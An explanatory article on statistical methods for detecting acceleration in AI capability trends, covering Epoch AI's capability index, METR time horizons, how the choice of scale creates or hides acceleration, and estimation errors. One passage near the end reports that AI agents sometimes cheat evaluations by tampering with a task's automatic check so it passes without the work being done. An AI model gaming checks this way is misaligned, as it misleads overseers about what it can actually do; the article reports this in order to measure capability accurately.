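# Statistical methods for detecting acceleration in AI capability trends

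## What speed and acceleration mean in a capability trend

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data how to write, calculate or code. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new models every few months, and researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test problems. The scores have risen for years, and researchers now debate whether they are rising faster than before and whether AI systems are themselves the reason.

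A capability series is a list of AI models' capability scores, ordered by date. Its speed is its first derivative with respect to time, for instance the number of points it gains per year. Its acceleration is the second derivative, which is how fast the speed changes, in points per year per year. A series that gains the same number of points every year for a decade has speed but no acceleration.

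Suppose the best model of each year scores 10, 20, 30 and 40 on one test, and 10, 20, 40 and 80 on another.

| Year | Series A | Gain | Series B | Gain | Series B, in doublings since year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 10 | | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 80 | 40 | 3 |

Series A gains 10 points every year, so its speed is constant and its acceleration is zero. Series B gains 10, 20 and then 40 points in successive years, so its speed is increasing, which means it is accelerating.

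Series B is also exponential, meaning it multiplies by the same factor in every period (here, by two). Analysts usually take the logarithm of such a series. The last column of the table shows the base-2 logarithm, which counts doublings (0, 1, 2, 3). On this scale, the series is a straight line with a speed of one doubling per year and no acceleration.

The same data can be called "exponential" and "accelerating", or "steady" if the speaker is thinking in logarithms. Someone looking at the raw scores sees progress speeding up, while someone looking at the same scores on a logarithmic chart sees a straight line and reports that the rate hasn't changed. Both are right, but they will disagree until one of them mentions the scale. A change of scale can also make steady progress look like a slowdown, as it does when series A is measured in doublings (0, 1, 1.58, 2).

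### The two series most used

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) because single benchmarks soon stop being useful for comparing models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or all score 100%, and that models now improve so fast that they spend little time between those extremes. The ECI therefore combines many benchmarks (41, by Epoch AI's count) and estimates one score per model from all its results. Good results on hard benchmarks raise the score most.

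One ECI point has no natural meaning. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Benchmark scores make the size of a point easier to judge. In data from Epoch AI, a small model called GPT-5 nano has an ECI of about 139 and solves 8% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, while the somewhat larger GPT-5 mini has an ECI of about 142 and solves 19%. The same three-point gap would make almost no difference on a test that both models already pass. Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that the step from 100 to 110 is as impressive as the step from 140 to 150, but it warns that the slope of a trend means nothing in absolute terms. We therefore can't call 15 points a year fast or slow in itself, but we can compare it with the previous year's rate and say,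 for example, that it has doubled.

The other series, measured in units of time, comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates leading AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to work through self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own checks. AI agents, which are models equipped with tools, then attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve of the probability of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

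The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A model with this horizon also cannot do every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals were also new to each task, so two hours here is closer to two hours of work by a new hire than by someone who knows the project.

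Time horizons have grown multiplicatively, so people quote their speed as a doubling time. The newsletter Understanding AI gives a rounded series: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From GPT-4 to o1, the time horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, or one doubling about every six months. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, it grew fourfold in six months, or one doubling every three months. On these figures, growth accelerates when measured in minutes, as it would for any exponential, and also when measured in doublings, which is a stronger finding.

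When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that held exactly, a straight line in the ECI and an exponential in the time horizon would be the same progress in different units. Acceleration in the time horizon is therefore best understood as acceleration in its logarithm.

### Estimates and their errors

Researchers can't observe a model's capability directly, so they estimate it from test results. If METR had picked a different hundred or so tasks, its estimate of the same model's time horizon would have been somewhat different. The standard error is the typical size of this random error. It does not include errors that push every result in the same direction, such as those caused by tasks that happen to suit AI models.

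A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range around an estimate. The 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors to each side, so an estimate of 15 with a standard error of 2 has an interval of about 11 to 19. The 95% means that if we repeatedly collected new data and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value, provided the method's assumptions held.

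In practice these ranges can be very wide. METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end is about eleven times the lower. It calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing tasks at random from its own collection and recalculating the time horizon to see how much it varies. One of the method's main authors wrote in the same note that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 falls inside the interval for Opus 4.5, but this makes it seem less certain which model is better than it really is. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so a comparison between two of them has a smaller error than either estimate alone.

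A trend can be fairly clear even when its individual points are uncertain. Time horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so an error of a factor of two at one point barely changes the slope of the line. Acceleration is harder to estimate because it is a difference between speeds. Suppose an index gained 14 points a year in one period and 20 in the next, and each speed has a standard error of 2. The increase is 6 points a year. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the increase is the square root of 2² + 2², or about 2.8, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 11.5. An analyst with these data would know each speed reasonably well but could barely tell whether the pace had risen slightly or nearly doubled.

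Some methods for detecting acceleration also use the terms prior and posterior. A prior is the set of probabilities an analyst assigns before seeing the data, and a posterior is what those probabilities should become afterwards. An analyst who gives a 20% chance that progress has accelerated starts with odds of 1 to 4. If the scores are three times as likely under acceleration as under a steady trend, the odds become 3 to 4, a posterior probability of 43%. A colleague who started at 50% would reach 75% with the same scores. The posterior depends on both the prior and the data, so a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell how much each contributed.

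### Rising, rising faster, and why

Much of the interest in acceleration comes from the idea of recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. A company uses its current model for part of its coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner, and that model takes over more of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". The wider sense is more useful for interpreting trends, since AI help could accelerate capability gains long before AI development stopped needing human researchers.

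Three claims tend to run together in discussions of this idea.

1. Capability is rising.
2. Capability is rising faster than before.
3. AI is the cause of the faster rise.

A list of scores in date order is enough to show that AI capabilities are improving, and hardly anyone who follows the field disputes that. Showing that the improvement is accelerating requires estimates of two speeds, or of one speed and its rate of change, with errors small enough to show that the speed changed. Epoch AI found strong support for acceleration over a single straight-line trend since 2023 in three of the four measures it examined. The claim that AI help has sped up progress depends on what would have happened without that help, which no capability series can show.

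Epoch AI's result shows how the second claim can hold while the third stays open. The speed-up seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A new kind of model can steepen a trend, and human researchers can invent one without much help from AI. AI could also speed up research without accelerating the scores. If progress gets harder as the easy improvements run out, AI help might only keep a series on its old trend line.

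METR treated the two claims separately when it studied Anthropic from the inside in 2026. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found the benchmark capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a figure it called uncertain. The 1.9 figure describes a series of scores, while the 80% figure is a judgement about causes that rests on other material.

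### Why safety thresholds depend on the difference

Several AI companies have committed to stronger precautions once their models reach a stated level of danger. How long they have to prepare depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a company decides that models 30 index points above today's will need much better protection against theft. At a steady 15 points a year, it has two years. If the speed starts at 15 points a year and grows by 15 points per year each year, it has about 1.24 years, or fifteen months, which is the solution of 30 = 15*t* + ½ · 15*t*². Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a response quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration of AI progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow.

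Some thresholds refer to acceleration. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in effect from July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and the doubling must be plausibly attributable to the automation of research rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs. These conditions match the second and third claims almost word for word. Rising capability alone does not meet the threshold. A company that doubled its pace only by buying more chips would meet the first condition but not the second.

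"Twice the rate" is a ratio of speeds, which suits an index whose points have no meaning in themselves, but it requires reliable estimates of both the old and new speeds. "Plausibly attributable" is a much lower bar than proof. A cautious company might want a low bar because precautions take time to put in place and a late alarm would be of little use. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by that point to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

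The cause also affects what a company should expect next. Acceleration from a single new technique may fade once developers have exploited it. Acceleration from computing power depends on budgets and the supply of chips. If AI is causing the acceleration, each model may shorten the wait for the next one, and a forecast that extends the current speed would then underestimate progress.

People with extensive access to the evidence can still disagree about whether a company has crossed such a line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July 2026 models posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

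## How the choice of scale can create or remove acceleration

Let *C* be the capability of the best AI model on one scale and *y* the same capability on another, so that *y* = *g*(*C*). Suppose only that *g* is an increasing function, which means that both scales put models in the same order. If *C*′ is the speed on the first scale and *C*″ the acceleration, the chain rule of calculus gives the speed on the second:

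*y*′ = *g*′(*C*) · *C*′

Since *g*′ is positive, *y*′ has the same sign as *C*′. Capability that rises on one scale rises on every scale that keeps the order. Differentiating again gives the acceleration:

*y*″ = *g*″(*C*) · (*C*′)² + *g*′(*C*) · *C*″

The second term has the same sign as *C*″, but the sign of the first depends on the curvature of *g*. The first term is positive where the new scale stretches the higher levels and negative where it compresses them. If *C*″ is zero, only the first term remains, and the new scale shows an acceleration or slowdown that the old one did not. The first term also grows with the square of the speed, so a change of scale bends a fast-moving series more than a slow one.

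The order of models from least to most capable does not, on its own, give any information about acceleration. In any smoothly rising series, we can label each level of capability with the number of years the best models took to reach it. These labels keep the models in order, and progress on this scale is a straight line that rises by one year per year. Squaring the labels bends the line upwards and taking their square roots bends it downwards, but the models stay in the same order.

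### One history on three scales

Suppose the longest task that a model can complete starts at 15 minutes and doubles in length every six months. Suppose also that a model that can complete tasks of up to *h* minutes scores *h*/(*h* + 240) on a test. A model then scores 50% when it can complete four-hour tasks, and no model reaches 100%.

| Year | Task length (minutes) | Gain | Doublings | Gain | Test score | Gain (points) |
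|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | | 0 | | 6% | |
| 1 | 60 | 45 | 2 | 2 | 20% | 14 |
| 2 | 240 | 180 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 30 |
| 3 | 960 | 720 | 6 | 2 | 80% | 30 |
| 4 | 3,840 | 2,880 | 8 | 2 | 94% | 14 |

Acceleration is positive when measured in minutes and zero when measured in doublings. When measured in test scores, it is positive up to 50% and negative after that. The test produces this S-shape because a percentage has to flatten out as it nears 100%. How sharply the curve bends depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty make a benchmark very sensitive within a narrow range of capability and insensitive outside it, while a wide spread of difficulty gives some sensitivity everywhere.

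If we take doublings as the true measure of growth, other scales can hide a real change of pace. If growth slows from 2 doublings in the first year to 1.5 in the second and 1 in the third, a task length of 15 minutes rises to 60, 170 and 339 minutes. The yearly gains of 45, 110 and 170 minutes still look like acceleration. Test scores can also hide a speedup. If growth jumped from 2 doublings to 3 in the fourth year of the table, the score would rise by 17 points that year, after 30 the year before, which would look like a slowdown.

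### What a linear rescaling preserves

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a linear rescaling, *y* = *aC* + *b* with *a* positive. Because *g*″ is zero, *y*′ = *aC*′ and *y*″ = *aC*″. Acceleration therefore keeps its sign and is multiplied by *a*. The slope ratio does not change, because *a* cancels when we divide one slope by another. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) states more generally that such a rescaling preserves all qualitative claims about growth.

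Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the ECI frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. If Epoch AI had set its two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 0 and 1 instead of 130 and 150, those rates would be about 0.4 and 0.75. The difference between the rates would shrink from 7 to 0.35, but their ratio would still be about 1.9. Percentage differences between scores, however, depend on where the scale puts zero. GPT-5 scores 15% more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published scale, but the percentage is undefined on the scale from 0 to 1 because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0. A doubling time for the ECI is therefore meaningless.

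An interval scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, but the differences between its values are meaningful. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a hypothetical capability score from item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the ECI. If the ECI is an interval scale, the ratio of two of its slopes is meaningful.

A non-linear change of scale *g* multiplies the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one by *g*′(later level)/*g*′(earlier level). This factor determines how distorted a scale would have to be to explain away a speed-up. The ECI's growth rose from 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024. For real progress to have stayed steady, a point gained after that date would have to represent only about 53% as much progress as a point gained before it.

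### Whether capability has a natural vertical axis

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis rejects Epoch AI's view that the ECI is linear in capability. He separates two links, one from a test score to the trait the test measures and one from that trait to what people care about. Loose links are enough to support claims about order. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. But both links would have to be almost exact to support the claim that the first pupil is 50% better, or to compare the gap between these two pupils with the gap between two others.

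The gaps between models' ECI scores depend on an assumed S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to its score on each benchmark. On the standard curve, a model that scores 50% is one unit above a model that scores 27%, and a model that scores 88% is three units above the model that scores 27%. A straight line with its ends cut off fits the benchmark data just as well, with an R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-shaped curve. Lewis accepts that using the straight line instead would hardly change the overall trend. He objects more to the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, only stretched or shifted. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the size of the gaps between them.

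Using ranks doesn't solve the problem of choosing a scale, because ranks depend on how many models are released. A company that released a hundred small upgrades before its next big model would seem to progress in a burst, while a company that released only the big model would gain a single rank.

Time horizons have a true zero and meaningful ratios, so we could treat minutes as a direct measure of capability. Lewis quotes 50% time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, so on this reading the step between the two versions would be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. Linear rescaling doesn't remove this strange result, because it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. The logarithm of the time horizon would then be closer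 to what we mean by capability. It also tracks the plain share of METR's tasks that a model completes, which rises by about six percentage points each time the horizon doubles. But he grants that the numbers are consistent with either reading.

### One speed-up or one artefact

The argument applies most strongly to the 2024 speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and calls it consistent with a 40% acceleration in the time horizon in October 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* also uses the ECI to check that the faster growth of time horizons does not come from METR's choice of tasks. If the two measures share a distortion, their agreement is much weaker evidence that progress accelerated.

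Lewis thinks they may share one. METR's test combines very short software tasks with longer ones. The share of tasks that leading models complete starts rising faster at about 25%, close to where the short tasks run out. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps that all have to succeed, which magnifies small differences in reliability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, while a model at 95% completes it 60% of the time. Steady improvement on single steps could therefore look like a speed-up once models moved on to the longer tasks.

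He sees something similar in the ECI. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the new reasoning models were strong. On average, their discrimination (how steeply scores rise with capability) is about 1.5 times that of older benchmarks. Of the four measures in Epoch AI's study, only WeirdML, a coding benchmark with lower discrimination, showed no acceleration.

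Epoch AI suggests another explanation for the exception, which is that WeirdML allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a bend in the trend reliably.

Lewis rightly calls his evidence far from conclusive. The model behind the ECI estimates each benchmark's discrimination and should correct for it, so the same pattern could also mean that the correction worked and progress really did speed up. He considered recalculating the ECI using only the older or only the newer benchmarks, but did not try it because the sparser data would probably hide any change of trend, real or not.

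*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of the faster trend to around February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September. Several non-reasoning models already lie on the faster trend, which also counts against explanations that begin with reasoning models. The timing fits either an artefact where METR's two task sets meet or a real improvement in training methods before o1-preview.

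METR warned that Anthropic's own index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### Reasons to prefer one scale

Even Lewis considers some order-preserving scales better than others. He accepts that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power. It remains unclear whether anyone can justify a scale well enough to trust the curvature of a trend measured on it.

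An analyst can choose between scales by checking which one has given more accurate forecasts when the trend is extrapolated in a straight line. For example, rounded time horizons were 3 hours in August 2025 and 12 hours in February 2026. Extending a straight line to February 2027 gives 30 hours on a linear scale and 192 hours on a logarithmic scale, and later measurements can show which forecast was closer. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of time horizons because it makes progress roughly linear. If an exponential curve then fits the logarithm better than a straight line does, the time horizon itself is growing double-exponentially, which is a far stronger claim than exponential growth.

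Forecasting dates avoids part of the dispute over scale. If the best model reaches a given level in March 2027 on one scale, it reaches that level in the same month on every other scale. Analysts who extrapolate on different scales will forecast different dates, but they can compare their errors without agreeing on what capability is.

A scale also gains support when it predicts a separate measurement. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the AECI predicts the logarithm of the 50% time horizon with an R² above 0.99, and the fitted line gives a horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that the ECI is more likely than the logarithm of the time horizon to be linear in AI progress, because a higher score requires gains on several benchmarks that are hard for other models. If the fit holds, the choice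 between the two measures matters little, since each is nearly a linear rescaling of the other. This agreement makes the common scale useful for forecasting, but it does not show that the scale is undistorted, because two measures with the same distortion would also agree.

Others would measure what the work is worth. Labour is paid by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful, but the evidence for this is poor. Lewis notes that while time horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of programmers went from a 20% loss of productivity to a 20% gain, and the second figure has many caveats. He still thinks money is the least bad axis because people care about it directly, though what customers pay for an upgrade shows how much they value it, not how much more capable the model is.

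Trends in revenue can also mislead, even though money has a true zero and a fixed unit. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) gives the combined revenue growth of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, as 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold at an annual rate in early 2026. That is acceleration even on a logarithmic scale. Yet OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic at about tenfold, and the total sped up as Anthropic's share increased. When two quantities grow exponentially at different steady rates, the growth rate of their total always rises. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped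 up.

An analyst can also fix the scale before the data arrive. This doesn't make the scale correct, but it prevents anyone from choosing the one that gives the answer they want. For an AI index, a claim fixed in advance would have to name the version of the index as well as the transformation and the test for acceleration, because the index itself can change. Epoch AI says that it may revisit the two reference scores of the ECI, which would be a harmless linear rescaling. But it also re-estimates all the scores together as new results come in, which can change the gaps between old models. On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a change of the index's method to a Bayesian model.

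### Time or compute on the horizontal axis

The choice of horizontal axis can also create or remove acceleration. Analysts usually plot training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose an index gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows threefold a year, the index gains 4.8 points a year. If compute then starts growing tenfold a year, the index gains 10 points a year. A plot of the index against time shows this acceleration, but a plot against compute on a logarithmic scale is a straight line throughout.

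The 2024 acceleration does not seem to disappear when time horizons are plotted against compute instead of time. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that compute and time horizons both historically grew roughly three- to fourfold a year. Growth in time horizons then rose to about tenfold a year while compute costs grew no faster, so time horizons also rose more steeply against compute. The line may still be straight against effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, since the post estimates that effective compute also grows about tenfold a year. METR's report on Anthropic, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, likewise rules out faster scaling of training compute as the reason for the company's recent acceleration.

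Which horizontal axis to use depends on the question. A company that has to finish its security work before a dangerous model arrives needs to see capability plotted against calendar time, whatever is driving the trend. A researcher who wants to know whether developers are getting more out of each unit of computing power needs to see it plotted against compute.

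## How a capability series is built and where its errors come from

An ECI score is calculated from a table with one row for each AI model, one column for each benchmark, and a percentage wherever somebody has run the test. Most of the table is empty. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Companies tend to stop reporting a benchmark once all their new models do well on it, so the oldest and newest models often have no test in common. The ECI compares them through the models in between, which have results on both old and new tests.

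### From benchmark results to an ECI score

One formula relates a model's capability to its score on a benchmark:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, close to 0% when its capability is far below that, and close to 100% when it is far above. The higher *α* is, the narrower the range of capability over which scores climb from near 0% to near 100%. Nobody can observe *C*, *D* or *α*, so a computer searches for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones.

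For a model with score *s*, we can rearrange the formula to get its capability:

*C* = *D* + ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))/*α*

Suppose three models took two tests, both with a slope of 1.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | |
| Middle model | 95% | 20% |
| New model | | 70% |

The easy test places the middle model 1.56 units above the old one, and the hard test places the new model 2.23 units above the middle one. Adding these gaps places the new model 3.79 units above the old one, although the two have no test in common.

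This comparison depends heavily on the middle model. If it had scored 97% on the easy test instead of 95%, it would be 2.09 units above the old model, and the new model and every later model that took only the hard test would also move up by about half a unit. A rise from 50% to 52% would have moved the estimate less than a sixth as far, because the S-curve is steepest in the middle. An error in the score of a model that links two sets of tests puts a false step, up or down, into the series at the date when one set replaces the other. Ho and colleagues reduce this risk by leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

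Other errors have a more predictable direction. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, contain mistakes, so scores stop rising at around 93%. The formula assumes that a score can reach 100%, and it can't separate two models that have both mastered the valid questions. Gains among the best models don't show up until a harder test is added, so progress can appear to slow and then speed up.

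Very hard new benchmarks may also exaggerate recent progress. Few models do well on them, so most results lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate the benchmarks' difficulty, *D*. In the rearranged formula, a higher *D* gives a higher *C* for the same score, so the first models to do reasonably well could have their capability overestimated until more results are available.

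The choice of benchmarks also affects the estimates, because the formula gives each model a single capability score. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If most new benchmarks test coding, progress at a company that is strong in coding will seem to accelerate. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves also roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same.

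### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express AI capabilities in human terms. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula behind the current estimates. It is another S-curve, but it uses the time a task takes humans instead of an estimated difficulty:

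probability of success = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

The task takes a human *t* hours, and *β* determines how quickly the AI agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is *h* · (1/4)^(1/*β*).

The data are passes and failures on about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. METR runs each agent several times on each task and finds the *h* and *β* that make the results most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one.

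For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon is 12 hours and the 80% time horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. On this curve, doubling task length from 12 to 24 hours reduces the success rate only from 50% to 40%. Small errors in the success rate therefore cause large errors in the time horizon. If the success rate on 12-hour tasks were 45% instead of 50%, with the same *β*, the time horizon would be about 8.6 hours.

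Failing very short tasks can also raise a model's estimated time horizon. Opus 4.6 fails a few that, according to the fitted curve, it should almost always pass. To accommodate these failures, the fit makes the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This change had a large effect only on Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the tasks, so the flaw in the fit exaggerates acceleration at the end of the series.

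Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation made all the curves slightly too shallow. The mistake lowered the 50% time horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, which made the trend too steep. Correcting it reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, or 1.3 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

The human times contain errors as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert guesses it uses when it has no timing are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones whose times were overestimated. This inflates the 50% time horizons of the best models but hardly affects those of models released before Opus 4.5, so it exaggerates recent acceleration.

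METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more random error to the human times, measuring how the time horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. Its figures for Opus 4.6 show how much the result depends on choices like these.

| Treatment of the Opus 4.6 results | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's estimate after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h |
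| The same *β* for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Without tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Without public tasks and adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

Using one *β* for all models has empirical support, since this version best predicted results on left-out tasks. METR thinks the drop without public tasks occurs because Opus 4.6 is very good at a handful of optimisation tasks that happen to be public. The drop might also suggest that the model had seen the answers, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

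These differences are large enough to change the conclusion about acceleration. The rounded figures gave a doubling time of three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, compared with about six months from GPT-4 to o1. The doubling time would be about four and a half months if Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, and about seven months, with no speed-up, if it had one of 5 hours 20 minutes. METR warns against relying on the adjusted values, because adding a similar amount of error sometimes left the time horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Still, an analyst shouldn't base a claim of acceleration on this one model.

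An agent sometimes cheats by passing a task's automatic check without doing the work as intended, for example by tampering with the check. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and human reviewers decide how to score them. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in two of six runs, cheats in two and fails in two. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if it counts as success, and 50% if we drop the runs with cheating. If newer models cheat more often, counting cheating as success exaggerates acceleration, but counting it as failure can hide real progress, because some of those models could have solved the task honestly.

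### Which models become points on the chart

Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to check whether the choice of points affected its findings. The first, which is the usual choice for both Epoch AI and METR, includes only frontier records. The second includes only named releases, meaning the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. The third, the daily maximum, gives each day the best score available by then, so it stays flat between records. The fourth, daily interpolation, draws a straight line from each record to the next.

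The daily maximum can make more frequent releases look like faster progress. Suppose capability rises by one point a month, and companies release a new model every six months for two years, then every month. The average daily maximum is 3 points in the first year, 15 in the second and 29.5 in the third. The average's yearly gain rises from 12 points to 14.5, although capability grew by 12 points every year, because monthly releases shortened the time before new capability appeared in the series. In the fourth year, the gain returns to 12. With daily interpolation, the gain is 12 points every year.

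A model can also set a frontier record by luck. If scores have independent standard errors of 2 points, the higher of two equally capable models' scores will be about 1.1 points too high on average, and the highest of ten will be about 3.1 points too high. A rise from two releases to ten would therefore add a false gain of 2 points, or about a month and a half of progress at 15 points a year. Epoch AI's main findings held under all four methods, which makes it less likely that they came from the choice of data points.

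Using only records also excludes models that would make progress look slower. In a statement quoted on the forum page *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7 was about one point above the trend its frontier models had followed up to Opus 4.6. That trend rose by 13.6 points a year on the AECI. But Claude Mythos Preview had already scored higher, so Opus 4.7 set no record and does not count towards the measured speed-up. Using only records is reasonable for measuring what the best model can do, but less useful for judging whether a developer's typical new model is improving faster.

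Companies use some models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, so a public series shows those models' capabilities late or not at all. If every model comes out four months after the company finishes it, the public series is the internal one shifted four months later, with the same speed and acceleration. But if the delay grows by one month every year, the public series shows only eleven-twelfths of the internal speed. An analyst who includes unreleased models only in the recent part of a series can also create a false speed-up, because the later points are then dated closer to when the capability first existed than the earlier points are. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that in Anthropic's case, including recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to about 1.9-fold.

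### Errors that models share

All the models in METR's series attempt largely the same tasks. If a task rated at ten hours really takes five, every model that solves it gets too much credit. METR calculates each model's confidence interval separately, and the intervals don't show how errors are correlated across models.

Suppose five recent models each have a standard error of 2 points. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the five has a standard error of 0.9. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the average is 1.8. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would think the estimate of the trend's recent level was about twice as precise as it is. With correlated errors, adding a sixth model tested on the same tasks would barely reduce the standard error.

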